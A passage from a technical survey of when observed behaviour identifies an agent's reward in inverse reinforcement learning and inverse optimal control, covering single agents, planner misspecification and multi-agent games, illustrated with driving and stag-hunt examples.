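$$\gamma\,\Phi(x_t) - \Phi(x_{t-1})$$

to the reward at every step. Over a whole trajectory almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(x_t) - \Phi(x_{t-1})\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0).$$

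The starting state is fixed. If every trajectory also ends in the same state, or if the task never ends and has $\gamma < 1$ and bounded $\Phi$, then every trajectory's total reward changes by the same amount. Global and local optima therefore stay the same, as do the maximum entropy probabilities.

Suppose two drivers are ten kilometres from home. The first cares only about travel time. The second cares about time just as much, but also gains two units of reward for every kilometre nearer home and loses two for every kilometre further away. These gains and losses total 20 units on any route home, so both drivers choose the same route. An analyst who attaches rewards to actions instead of places may infer a reward of two units for turning left at the church, if that turn leads a kilometre nearer home. If the council then reverses a one-way street so that the left turn leads away from home,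 both drivers will turn right, but a robot with the inferred reward will still gain two units by turning left.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits a given maximum entropy policy $\pi$. Pick any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward then produces $\pi$ and makes $v(x)$ the best total still available from $x$, counting the entropy bonus:

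$$r(x,u) = \tau \log \pi(u \mid x) + v(x) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(x') \mid x, u],$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $x'$ the next state. The data determine the first term and leave $v$ entirely free. Counting leads to the same conclusion. A town with 100 junctions and three exits from each has 300 rewards, but the driver's choices supply only 200 independent probabilities, because the three at each junction add up to one. That leaves one free number per junction. Setting $v$ to zero gives $r = \tau \log \pi$, which describes a driver who likes each turn exactly as much as they tend to take it. This reward fits perfectly and is useless in any other town.

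One known reward can anchor the others. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that brings economists' work on the same problem together with machine learning, mentions a condition that makes the reward unique: the analyst knows some policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Suppose the driver can stop at any junction and wait there, and waiting is worth nothing. Putting this action into the formula gives

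$$v(x) = -\frac{\tau \log \pi(\text{wait} \mid x)}{1-\gamma},$$

so a junction where the driver rarely waits must have something good ahead. Without an anchor, the analyst can only prefer some rewards to others, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does by favouring rewards that are sparse or have low rank. People who discount the future at a changing rate present a similar ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that the choices of a noisy agent who foresees its own changes of mind determine its reward up to a modified form of potential shaping.

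### The rank condition

Behaviour also does not identify the rewards of states the agent never visits or actions it never takes. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for a maximum entropy agent in a fixed environment, the only ambiguities are potential shaping and changes to these rewards.

When the reward is a weighted sum of $K$ features, an analyst can check how much the demonstrations leave open. Let $g^{(k)}$ be the gradient of feature $k$'s total with respect to the actions, with all the demonstrations stacked into one long vector, and let $G$ be the matrix that has these vectors as its columns. If the demonstrations are exact local optima without binding constraints, the true weights satisfy

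$$G\,\theta = 0 .$$

The ratios of the weights are unique exactly when $G$ has rank $K-1$. Each reduction of one in the rank leaves one more ratio free. In *3DIOC*, Qu, He and Duan (2024) derive a similar condition for linear systems with unknown dynamics. The analyst needs one recording of the optimal behaviour and another with varied inputs, and can then test uniqueness by computing a rank.

Suppose that the driver who passes cyclists also has a reason to stay near the kerb, so that the reward for moving over by $u$ metres is

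$$-a(u-1)^2 - b u^2 - c(u+1)^2 .$$

If the driver moves over by exactly 0.75 metres, $G$ is the single row $(0.5,\ -1.5,\ -3.5)$. This has rank 1, but identifying three weights requires rank 2, so any weights with $a = 3b + 7c$ fit. More cyclists don't help, even if the driver's actions vary enough to reveal the curvature. Raising $a$ and $c$ by one and lowering $b$ by two changes the reward by a constant, so the driver's behaviour beside a cyclist can't reveal that change.

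A demonstration with a horse does help, because the driver then wants two metres of clearance instead of one. If the true weights are 10, 1 and 1, the driver moves over by 1.58 metres. This observation adds a second row to $G$ and raises its rank to 2, so only the ratio $10:1:1$ fits both observations.

For imperfect demonstrations, the Hessians also carry information. If every change in the weights alters the gradient or Hessian of the reward at some demonstration, Levine and Koltun's approximate likelihood is strictly concave and has at most one best set of weights. If some change alters neither, a whole line of weights has the same likelihood. Such a change can, for example, alter the difference in height between two peaks of equal curvature on either side of an obstacle without affecting the likelihood.

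### More weights than gains

Correct features and varied states are still not always enough. Let $y_t$ be a car's offset from the lane centre and $s_t$ its sideways speed, with

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + s_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + u_t .$$

A driver on a very long road maximises the average of $-(y_t^2 + u_t^2)$. The Riccati equation gives $u_t = -0.48\,y_t - 1.25\,s_t$, so the analyst can measure two gains. A general quadratic reward has three weights on the state (for $y^2$, $s^2$ and $ys$) and one on the action. Setting the action's weight to one fixes the scale, but leaves three unknown weights and only two equations to determine them.

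Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, use this system to show that a continuum of rewards remains. For every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the reward

$$-\big(y_t^2 + \alpha(s_t^2 + 2 y_t s_t) + u_t^2\big)$$

produces the same two gains. The reason is potential shaping. Since $s_t^2 + 2y_t s_t = y_{t+1}^2 - y_t^2$, the extra terms cancel from one step to the next. A driver with $\alpha = 1$ cares about the next offset instead of the current one, and over a long drive the two add up to practically the same thing. The scatter of the actions would not help either, because under the maximum entropy model it is the same for every $\alpha$.

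More generally, Zhang and Ringh prove that another set of state weights fits the behaviour if and only if the value function can change in directions that the current action does not affect, while both the weights and the value function stay admissible. Here the steering changes the speed immediately but the offset only a step later. If the actions immediately affected every state variable and the weights on the actions were known, the state weights would be unique. An analyst could also assume that the reward contains no products of different variables, which rules out every $\alpha$ except zero. A car with six state dimensions and two controls has 12 gains but 23 unknown weights after fixing the scale. Assuming no products reduces the unknown weights to seven, but the driver's behaviour gives no reason to believe that assumption.

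Zhang and Ringh's estimator still converges to the correct gains as data accumulate, even when the analyst has only noisy measurements of the states. The analyst can therefore learn to predict how this driver will behave in this car without finding out what the driver wants.

### What the end of a drive reveals

If the drive ends at a fixed time, the agent's behaviour can identify a single set of state weights. Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018), in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, prove that the state weights are unique if the analyst knows the gains at every step and the drive has at least $n+2$ time points, where $n$ is the number of state dimensions. They assume a controllable system, known action weights and no extra penalty on the final state. For recorded trajectories instead of known gains, they give another rank condition. A single recording of the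 six-dimensional car needs at least 13 time points to meet it.

The end of the horizon matters because the drivers with different $\alpha$ steer differently there. Suppose the last offset that counts is the one before the final time point. With $\alpha = 0$, the driver makes no correction in the last two steps, because steering takes two steps to change the offset. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the reward includes the next offset too, so the driver still steers at the second-last step, with gains of 0.33 on the offset and 0.67 on the speed.

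But a driver with $\alpha = 0$ and an extra penalty of half the squared final offset would steer in exactly the same way. An analyst who doesn't know whether the driver has an extra penalty on the final offset therefore can't determine $\alpha$ from the steering. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (Yu, Ni and Jiang, 2026) proves that running and final weights can be traded off in this way whenever there are fewer controls than state variables and the running state weights are positive definite. The paper rules this out by assuming that the final weights are a known multiple of the running ones.

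Yu and colleagues also allow unknown dynamics. In one-dimensional lane keeping, with $x_t = a x_{t-1} + b u_t$, a driver with a constant gain $k$ leaves a fraction $a - bk$ of each deviation, so the analyst can't determine $a$ and $b$ separately. But the gain changes near the end of the drive. If it falls from 0.6 to 0.5 while the remaining fraction rises from 0.4 to 0.5, then $b = 1$ and $a = 1$. With several controls, the gains must vary in every direction of control. Yu and colleagues define three numbers that measure the spread of the states, the variation in the gains, and how clearly the behaviour distinguishes different costs. Their error bounds grow rapidly as any of the three approaches zero. On a long drive the gains hardly change until near the end, so hours of recording may add very little.

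Many people plan a few seconds ahead, take the first action and plan again. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) studies such planners. Every plan has the same length, so the gains stay constant and the analyst loses the information that changing gains near a fixed end would provide. With $n$ state dimensions, $m$ controls and no linear terms in the cost, the analyst can identify at most $mn$ weights after fixing the scale. Once the observed states span the state space, further observations add nothing. For a car with two states and one control, observations at two moments with linearly independent states provide all the available information about the weights.

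Their simulation has three unknown weights and only two gains, so the reward was not identifiable, and even with eight exact observations the inferred weights were somewhat wrong. The inferred reward was still useful when the planner's horizon dropped from ten steps to two. Re-planning with it gave an average action error of 0.38, compared with 1.86 for copying the old gains.

### Several environments

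Watching the same driver in a second car can distinguish rewards that predict the same behaviour in the first. Suppose the second car moves only half as far sideways per step at the same sideways speed, so that $y_{t+1} = y_t + \tfrac12 s_t$. The driver's gains on the offset and the speed are then 0.60 and 0.94 if $\alpha = 0$, and 0.54 and 0.98 if $\alpha = 1$. Both values of $\alpha$ give the same gains in the first car, but the analyst needs fairly precise measurements to detect the difference in the second.

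Cao and colleagues prove that a maximum entropy agent's reward is unique up to a constant if the analyst knows the agent's policy for that reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. Their formula has a separate free function $v$ in each environment, and the same reward must satisfy both versions. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that uniqueness fails when shaping with one potential in the first environment changes the reward in exactly the same way as shaping with another potential in the second.

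*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying a reward from behaviour in two and three environments. It also shows that behaviour can't identify the part of a reward that depends only on variables the agent can't affect. For example, drivers can't affect the weather, so their driving can't reveal how much they enjoy sunshine for its own sake. A robot that can't affect the weather either doesn't need to know this. The survey of dynamic discrete choice likewise reports that a reward can transfer to new dynamics without being fully identified, if the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent.

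Some environments are much more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that what an analyst can learn from an environment depends on how the feature totals of its trajectories can differ. This is a global counterpart of the rank condition that uses whole trajectories instead of small changes. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that choose which dynamics to observe next, with guarantees on how much data they need. All of this work assumes that the person's reward is the same in every environment.

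### Preferences and planning errors

It also assumes that the analyst knows how the person turns a reward into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They define a planner as a rule that turns a reward into a policy. Observation can't identify both the planner and the reward, because for any reward and any policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because a planner can specify behaviour for each of them.

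The consequences could be serious for a robot that acts on the inferred reward. Whatever policy the robot follows, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that behaviour alone can't rule out.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that choosing the shortest doesn't solve the problem. They describe three degenerate explanations of behaviour, such as a commuter's. The commuter may want nothing and follow a fixed routine. They may want, at every moment, to do exactly what they are doing. Or they may hate exactly what they are doing and always choose the worst action. Given a program for the commuter's behaviour, each of these takes only a few more lines. The true explanation must also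 be able to produce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. A fourth explanation adds only two minus signs to the true one, reversing both the reward and the planner. This commuter wants delays and near misses but is very bad at getting them.

The argument works only if the programming language can express these operations briefly, because in a contrived language the true explanation could be the shortest by far. To conclude that a preference for simplicity picks the wrong explanation, one must also assume that the true one is clearly longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal reasons for this assumption but leave it as a conjecture. A full account of someone's biases contains many numerical details, such as why an irrelevant number sways people's bids more for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and even within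 one person when the order of the questions changes. Nobody has yet found a simple procedure for separating goals from mistakes.

These reasons don't establish the conjecture. The true explanation is surely complicated, but so is the behaviour, and only the difference in their complexity matters. If people pursue goals, the shortest program that produces their behaviour may well compute it from those goals, and the degenerate explanations would then be that program plus a few lines. The same reasoning would count against using simplicity to choose between theories in physics, where a list of everything that ever happened is a degenerate rival to the laws of nature.

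The margin would be small, however. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it about a thousand times less likely. But which explanation has the extra ten bits can depend on the description language. The shortest description of a brain also may not divide into a planner and a reward. The conjecture is therefore unproven, but an analyst has no good reason to rely on its being false.

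Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst must add normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree on when someone else has made a mistake. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways researchers have tried to improve the assumed planner, by adding known biases by hand and by learning the planner from data.

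Methods based on local optimality allow the same degenerate explanations, which here are zero weights, reversed signs and Levine and Koltun's dummy feature. Each step that rules them out, such as fixing the size of the weights or restricting their signs, adds a small normative assumption, and so does the choice of features.

### Small errors in the assumed planner

No planner model will be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even a small error in the model can greatly distort the inferred reward. To compare two rewards, they first standardise them by removing scale, potential shaping, and differences that cancel on average over the possible outcomes of an action. The distance between two rewards is 0 when they rank all policies the same way, 0.5 when the angle between the standardised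 rewards is 60 degrees, and 1 when the standardised rewards are opposites.

An error in the temperature does no harm because it changes only the scale. But if the analyst's discount factor is even slightly wrong, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. Suppose an analyst assumes a factor of 0.99 per minute when the driver's is 0.98. The inferred reward may contain a shaping term with a potential of 1,000 units per kilometre from home. At 0.99 this term cancels out and has no effect on behaviour. At 0.98 it leaves $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$ units per kilometre every minute, which is a strong incentive to stay away from home.

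The same happens when the assumed dynamics are slightly wrong. A reward of $+1{,}000$ for finding the barrier at the level crossing up and $-1{,}000$ for finding it down averages zero if the barrier is up half the time, as assumed, but $+20$ per attempt if it is actually up 51% of the time.

Their remaining negative result is that, for any continuous planner model, including the maximum entropy model, two almost identical policies can come from almost opposite rewards, so a small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For example, a driver who slightly prefers the river road may take it on 50.5% of trips, while one who slightly prefers the motorway may take the river road on 49.5%, and few analysts could tell the two drivers apart. The result relies on nearly indifferent agents, so it is less worrying for a driver who takes the same road every day.

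All these results describe the worst case. The huge shaping term appears only if the learner is free to return any reward that fits. A penalty on large weights would make it unlikely, and a short list of features may be unable to express it. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the rewards could avoid some of their results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward. Ordinary mistakes can cause serious errors that are not catastrophic. For example, the observer who ignored a driver's motor noise inferred a penalty on effort twice as large as the true one.

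Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, too can construct small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they show that under further assumptions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. One assumption is that the log likelihood curves downward at a rate of at least $\mu$ in every direction, so that an error of size $e$ in its slope moves the best-fitting weights by at most $e/\mu$. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues also assume a unique best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and never examine whether the curvature condition holds in practice. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that the plain distance between two rewards, which Hong and colleagues use, can be small even when the rewards have very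 different effects.

Both objections are weaker when the reward is a weighted sum of a few features. If the rank condition for gradients and Hessians holds, the approximate likelihood has at most one best set of weights, and the analyst can compute $\mu$ at the solution. If $\mu$ is small, a slightly wrong planner could give very different weights.

Jin and colleagues measured the effect of a realistic mistake, treating the actions of a constantly re-planning agent as a single long plan. With exact data and a new horizon of two steps, the mistake raised the average prediction error from 0.38 to 0.79. With 5% noise in the actions, the wrong model did about as well as the right one, with an error of 0.34 compared with 0.35. They suggest that the noise masked the mismatch, but the simulation was small, so the similar errors may also be due to chance.

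### Local optimality as an assumption about the planner

Any reward that makes a demonstration globally optimal also makes it locally optimal. Assuming only local optimality therefore leaves every candidate reward that assuming global optimality would leave, plus others. This larger set is more likely to include the true reward, but there are more candidates to choose from.

Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that a mistake about which options a person chose from can sometimes be catastrophic for the inferred reward. The local assumption is therefore the safer of the two when the demonstrator is a commuter who has never considered the motorway.

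The inferred reward can still be wrong if the demonstration is not locally optimal. Suppose the driver who passes cyclists weighs clearance three times as heavily as staying central, but overestimates every sideways movement by 20%. The driver aims to move over by 0.75 metres but moves only 0.625. This is not locally optimal, because moving over a little further would have been better. An analyst who assumes it is will infer a ratio of 1.7 instead of 3, and will get the same wrong ratio from watching the driver pass more cyclists.

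A change in the environment may expose a mistake of this kind, but only if we make another assumption. If roadworks close the river road for a week and the commuter stays on the motorway afterwards, most people would conclude that the commuter had not known how fast the motorway was. They would be assuming that people who discover something better stick with it. A commuter who knew both roads well and had grown tired of the river would also have stayed on the motorway.

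## Which rewards the behaviour of several agents can identify

A driver's choices at a junction depend on what other drivers tend to do there. An analyst can learn from recordings how rewarding each action is for the driver when the others behave as usual, but not necessarily how the driver would act if their behaviour changed.

### Rewards averaged over the other agents

Suppose two cars often meet at a junction. The first driver either goes or waits. The second brakes half the time and keeps going the other half. The first driver has to choose without knowing which it will be, and goes 73% of the time. Under the maximum entropy model with a temperature of one, the log odds of going equal its average advantage over waiting, which is $\log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$. Let $x$ be the advantage of going when the second driver brakes and $y$ the advantage when the second driver keeps going. The recordings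 then supply a single equation,

$$\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 y = 1 .$$

One solution is $x = y = 1$, which describes a driver in a hurry who doesn't care what the other car does. Another is $x = 3$ and $y = -1$, which describes a driver who wants to go only if the other car brakes. Now suppose the other car's driver becomes more cautious and brakes 90% of the time. The hurried driver still goes 73% of the time. The driver with $x = 3$ and $y = -1$ now has an average advantage of $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 1 = 2.6$ and goes 93% of the time. Before the change, both would go equally often, so more recordings from that period could not distinguish them.

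An agent with $m$ actions, facing another with $n$, has $(m-1)n$ unknown advantages, but each fixed policy of the other agent gives only $m-1$ equations. The analyst therefore needs to see $n$ sufficiently different policies of the other agent. With several other agents, $n$ is the number of their joint actions, which is 512 for nine other agents with two actions each.

In a one-off meeting, behaviour also can't identify any part of a reward that depends only on the other agents' actions. In the narrow-lane example, each driver received $-(1-u_1-u_2)^2 - u_i^2$ and moved over by a third of a metre. Suppose each driver also dislikes the other's inconvenience, which adds $-u_j^2$ to the reward. Neither driver can affect that term, so both still move over by a third of a metre. But the sum of the two rewards is now highest when each moves over by a third of a metre, whereas for selfish drivers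 it was highest at 0.4 metres. A road authority that wanted to maximise the sum would therefore ask selfish drivers, but not considerate ones, to move over further, and it couldn't tell from the recordings which kind of driver it had.

Summing the agents' rewards is also a problem because the scale of each agent's reward can be chosen independently. Setting both temperatures to one fixes the scales, but it assumes that drivers who act equally consistently have the same amount at stake.

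### One equilibrium out of several

Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards that would make the observed policies a Nash equilibrium. They illustrate it with the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can settle for a hare. Suppose the analyst always sees both hunt the stag. The rewards are then feasible if neither hunter would gain by switching to the hare alone. What happens when the partner hunts a hare can be anything at all. (Their general formula for such equilibria, as printed, would also restrict those rewards, which contradicts the example.)

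The table shows the true rewards of the first and second hunter, followed by two false games that fit the observations equally well.

| First hunter, second hunter | True game | False game A | False game B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 3, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the true game, both hunters choosing hares is also an equilibrium. Game A lacks this equilibrium because the stag is always the better choice. Game B lacks it too, and has two new ones in which one hunter goes for the stag and the other for a hare. A robot that planned with game B might chase a hare while its human partner waited for help with the stag.

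A single agent's optimal policies all have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one the analyst sees or the robot later follows. Equilibria can differ in value, as they do here. Freihaut and Ramponi consider restricting the set to rewards that preserve every equilibrium of the true game. But the analyst has seen only one equilibrium, and Freihaut and Ramponi note that computing even one is intractable in general. A constant reward would also meet this condition if ties count, since it makes every pair of policies an equilibrium.

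Pooling recordings from different equilibria causes a further error. Suppose half the recorded pairs always hunt stags and half always hunt hares. In the pooled data, hunters choose the stag half the time. An analyst who assumes one equilibrium with independent random choices infers that the stag's average advantage against a 50/50 partner is zero, when it is really $\tfrac12 \times 3 - \tfrac12 \times 1 = 1$. The analyst can detect the mistake because partners' choices always match, which is evidence against independent choice. If the analyst sorts the pairs by equilibrium first, the two groups together are more informative than either alone, because they show that the stag is at least as good as the hare when the partner hunts the stag, and no better when the partner hunts a hare. This excludes both false games.

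### What random choices add

Freihaut and Ramponi then turn to entropy-regularised games, in which each agent follows the maximum entropy model given the others' policies. Every action now has some probability, so the data supply equations where a Nash equilibrium supplied only inequalities. For an agent with policy $\mu$ facing another with policy $\nu$,

$$\sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\, R(s,a,b) = \tau \log \mu(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a],$$

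where $b$ is the other agent's action, $\tau$ the temperature and $V$ a free function of the state. This is Cao and colleagues' formula for one agent, with the reward replaced by its average over the other agent's actions.

In the true stag hunt, the advantage of the stag is 3 against a partner who hunts the stag and $-1$ against one who hunts a hare, as for the second kind of driver at the junction. With temperatures of 2 and 1, the hunters choose the stag 78% and 89% of the time. (The paper lists the regularisation weights as 0.5 and 1, but its probabilities match temperatures of 2 and 1.) If the analyst knows that both hunters have the same rewards, their choices give

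$$0.89x + 0.11y = 2.58, \qquad 0.78x + 0.22y = 2.14,$$

and the solution is $x \approx 3$ and $y \approx -1$. Freihaut and Ramponi point out that the four separate rewards remain unknown, but these two differences are all that affects the hunters' choices.

Identifying the rewards depends mostly on the assumption that the hunters have the same rewards. Without it, the first hunter's behaviour gives only the left-hand equation, which $x = y = 2.58$ also satisfies. With those values, hunting the stag would always be better for that hunter, as in game A.

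Regularisation does not always leave a single equilibrium, although Freihaut and Ramponi assume that it does. It does in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, but in the stag hunt it does so only if the choices are random enough. If both temperatures are 0.25, there are equilibria in which each hunter chooses the stag about 3%, 13% or nearly 100% of the time. The equations for the rewards hold at every equilibrium, so having several does little harm to the inference. However, correct rewards may not be enough to predict what the hunters will do.

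Freihaut and Ramponi also show that the reward in a zero-sum game is unique up to a constant if it splits into one term for each player's action. In a one-off game, this assumption rules out in advance that the advantage of going at the junction depends on whether the other car brakes.

### How many samples the feasible set needs

The analyst must also estimate the policies from a limited number of observations. Freihaut and Ramponi assume a simulator that the analyst can query for any state and any combination of actions. Apart from constants and logarithms, they prove that

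$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, S\, m\, n}{(1-\gamma)^4\, \epsilon^2\, \Delta^4}$$

samples are enough for two agents with random choices. Here $S$ is the number of states, $R_{\max}$ the largest reward, $\epsilon$ the permitted gain from deviating, and $\Delta$ the smallest probability of any action. Halving $\Delta$ multiplies the bound by 16. With more agents, the product $mn$ includes a factor for each one, so for ten actions each it grows from 100 with two agents to 100,000 with five. The guarantee covers the set as a whole, and an analyst who picks one reward from it may still pick the wrong one.

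Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, find the minimum number of samples needed for one-off games with two players. If the players follow an exact Nash equilibrium, no number is enough in the worst case. Suppose one driver never goes at the junction, and another goes once in a million meetings. A driver in an exact equilibrium never picks a worse action, so waiting must be at least as good as going for the first driver and exactly as good for the second. The two feasible sets are very different, but the analyst would need about three million recordings for a 95% chance of seeing the second driver go at least once. Rarer actions would need still more.

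The problem becomes solvable if every action that a player uses has at least some known minimum probability. It also becomes solvable if the players may fall short of their best reply by up to $\alpha$. In that case, Barbara and colleagues prove that the analyst needs on the order of

$$\frac{n + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2 \alpha}$$

samples when $\epsilon$ is small, where $n$ is the number of actions per player, $\epsilon$ now stands for the error in the rewards and $\delta$ for the probability of a larger error. With ten actions, $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 130,000 before constants. The method that achieves it is simple. The analyst counts how often each player takes each action and keeps all the rewards for which those frequencies are an approximate equilibrium, which a list of linear inequalities describes.

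### Rank conditions in competitive games

Features can shrink the feasible set to a single point. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies zero-sum games with entropy regularisation, in which the first player's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. The second player's reward is its negative, so both players' choices carry information about the same weights. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, the first player's log odds give $m-1$ linear equations in the weights and the second player's give $n-1$. Liao and colleagues prove that the weights are unique exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank $d$, which requires $d \le m+n-2$. With ten actions per player, there are 100 unknown reward values but only 18 equations, so the reward cannot be identified without features.

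The junction shows how the second player's behaviour can help. Suppose, for the sake of the example, that whatever the first driver gains the second loses, and that neither gains anything when the first driver waits. The weights are then just $x$ and $y$. Since the second driver brakes exactly half the time, braking and keeping going must be equally good on average, and the equations become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.73 & -0.73 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

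The matrix has rank 2, and the only solution is $x = y = 1$. If $x$ were 3 and $y$ were $-1$, braking would reduce the second driver's reward by more, and they would brake less than half the time.

This conclusion depends on the assumption about waiting. Suppose instead that when the first driver waits, their reward changes by an unknown $z$ if the second driver brakes. There are now three unknowns and two equations, and the solutions $x = 3$, $y = -1$, $z = -2.92$ and $x = y = 1$, $z = 0$ fit equally well.

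When the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues estimate the whole feasible set by keeping every weight vector whose norm is below a chosen limit and whose squared error in the equations is below a threshold. If the threshold shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of samples, the estimated set contains the true feasible set with high probability and approaches it at a rate of $1/\sqrt N$. The theoretical threshold depends on the smallest action probability, which the analyst doesn't know exactly.

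In games with several steps, the reward at one step is unique only if the rank condition holds at that step and every later one, because players take future rewards into account. The condition also fails if some combination of features depends on the state alone, so it rules out potential shaping by restricting which features can be used.

These results assume the temperature is known. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) instead fixes the length of the weight vector. It proves that the weights and the temperature are then both unique exactly when the matrix has full column rank and the players don't choose all their actions equally often. Fixing the length still sets the scale by convention, as fixing the temperature does.

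### Linear-quadratic games and very large populations

In linear-quadratic games, the other players' feedback gains have the same role as the 50/50 mix at the junction. The lane-keeping assistant always corrected 35.5% of a deviation, so its squared effort was always 0.126 times the squared deviation. If a driver puts weight $q$ on squared deviation and weight $s$ on the assistant's squared effort, they steer like one with $s = 0$ and a deviation weight of $q + 0.126s$, except at the ends of the drive. Weights of $q = 1$, $s = 0$ and $q = 0.874$, $s = 1$ therefore produce the same behaviour. With a stronger assistant whose gain is 0.6, the behaviours would differ, because the effective weights on deviation would be 1 and 1.23. For differential games in general, the solution sets computed by Günther, Handwerker and colleagues describe which weights produce the same behaviour, including when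 noise depends on the actions.

A mean-field game has so many agents that each responds only to the population as a whole. *Inverse Problems for Costs and Controls in LQG MFGs* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) studies a linear-quadratic version in which the analyst knows the dynamics and observes only the population's mean and covariance over time. Each agent has costs for its own state and effort, and another that depends on both its state and the population's mean.

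In a large population, an analyst can separate an agent's own aims from its reaction to the others. The agents' feedback gains depend only on the costs of their own state and effort, and the gains alone determine how the population's spread changes. The reaction to the crowd affects only the mean. The analyst can therefore estimate the gains from the spread, work out how the mean would have moved under those gains alone, and attribute the difference from the observed mean to the reaction to the crowd.

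The behaviour still doesn't determine a unique set of costs. Suppose that pedestrians' north–south and east–west movements are entirely separate in both the dynamics and the costs. Multiplying all the north–south costs by ten then changes nobody's behaviour, so the analyst can't learn which direction matters more to the pedestrians. Lambrecht and Laurière use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to choose one admissible set of costs that reproduces the behaviour.

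The proof that the equilibrium is unique relies on assumptions that exclude agents who gain by joining the crowd. The theory therefore does not cover a population that could gather in either of two places, like hunters who could settle on stags or hares.

### Varied opponents, starting states, shared features and interventions

The most direct remedy is to observe an agent with different opponents. At the junction, adding recordings in which the other car brakes 90% of the time gives $0.9x + 0.1y = 2.6$ for the driver who cares about the other car. Together with the earlier equation, this has the single solution $x = 3$, $y = -1$. The opponents must differ enough for the change in this driver's behaviour to be detectable. With 26 recordings of each opponent, that change would be about twice its standard error. If the new opponent braked 52% of the time instead of 90%, reaching the same ratio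 would take about 6,500 recordings of each.

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it under the maximum entropy model. They prove that an analyst sometimes needs to see responses to more than one leader policy, even if the aim is only to make good decisions and not to recover the exact reward. For some games, whichever single policy the leader uses during learning, no method can guarantee a loss below a fixed amount with probability greater than one half, however many responses it observes.

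Varied starting states help for a similar reason, as Lambrecht and Laurière show for large populations. If the state has $n$ dimensions, the covariance from one starting point determines only $n(n+1)/2$ of the $n^2$ numbers in the feedback gain. In two dimensions, for example, a circular crowd that rotates about its centre has the same covariance as one that stands still. A second population with a different initial spread can supply the missing number. Predicting the behaviour of a population with any starting mean also requires $n$ linearly independent starting means and gains that vary enough over time.

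Lambrecht and Laurière tested this in two dimensions with two starting populations and 100 random sets of parameters. The median errors in the reproduced trajectories were typically below 1%, but the errors in the estimated effort costs were relatively large. Varied starting states were therefore enough to predict behaviour but not to recover the costs. Although the trajectories came from the assumed model without measurement error, the second derivatives in the direct formulas caused numerical problems, so they fitted whole trajectories instead.

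The evidence for shared features comes from simulations by Liao and colleagues. In a game with two features, where one agent had four actions and the other had six, the errors in the weights fell roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ as the number of samples $N$ grew from 1,000 to a million. In another game, with six features and six actions per agent, the rank condition failed even though there were ten equations for the six weights. The estimated rewards did not converge to the true rewards in that game, although the predicted behaviour still converged to the true behaviour.

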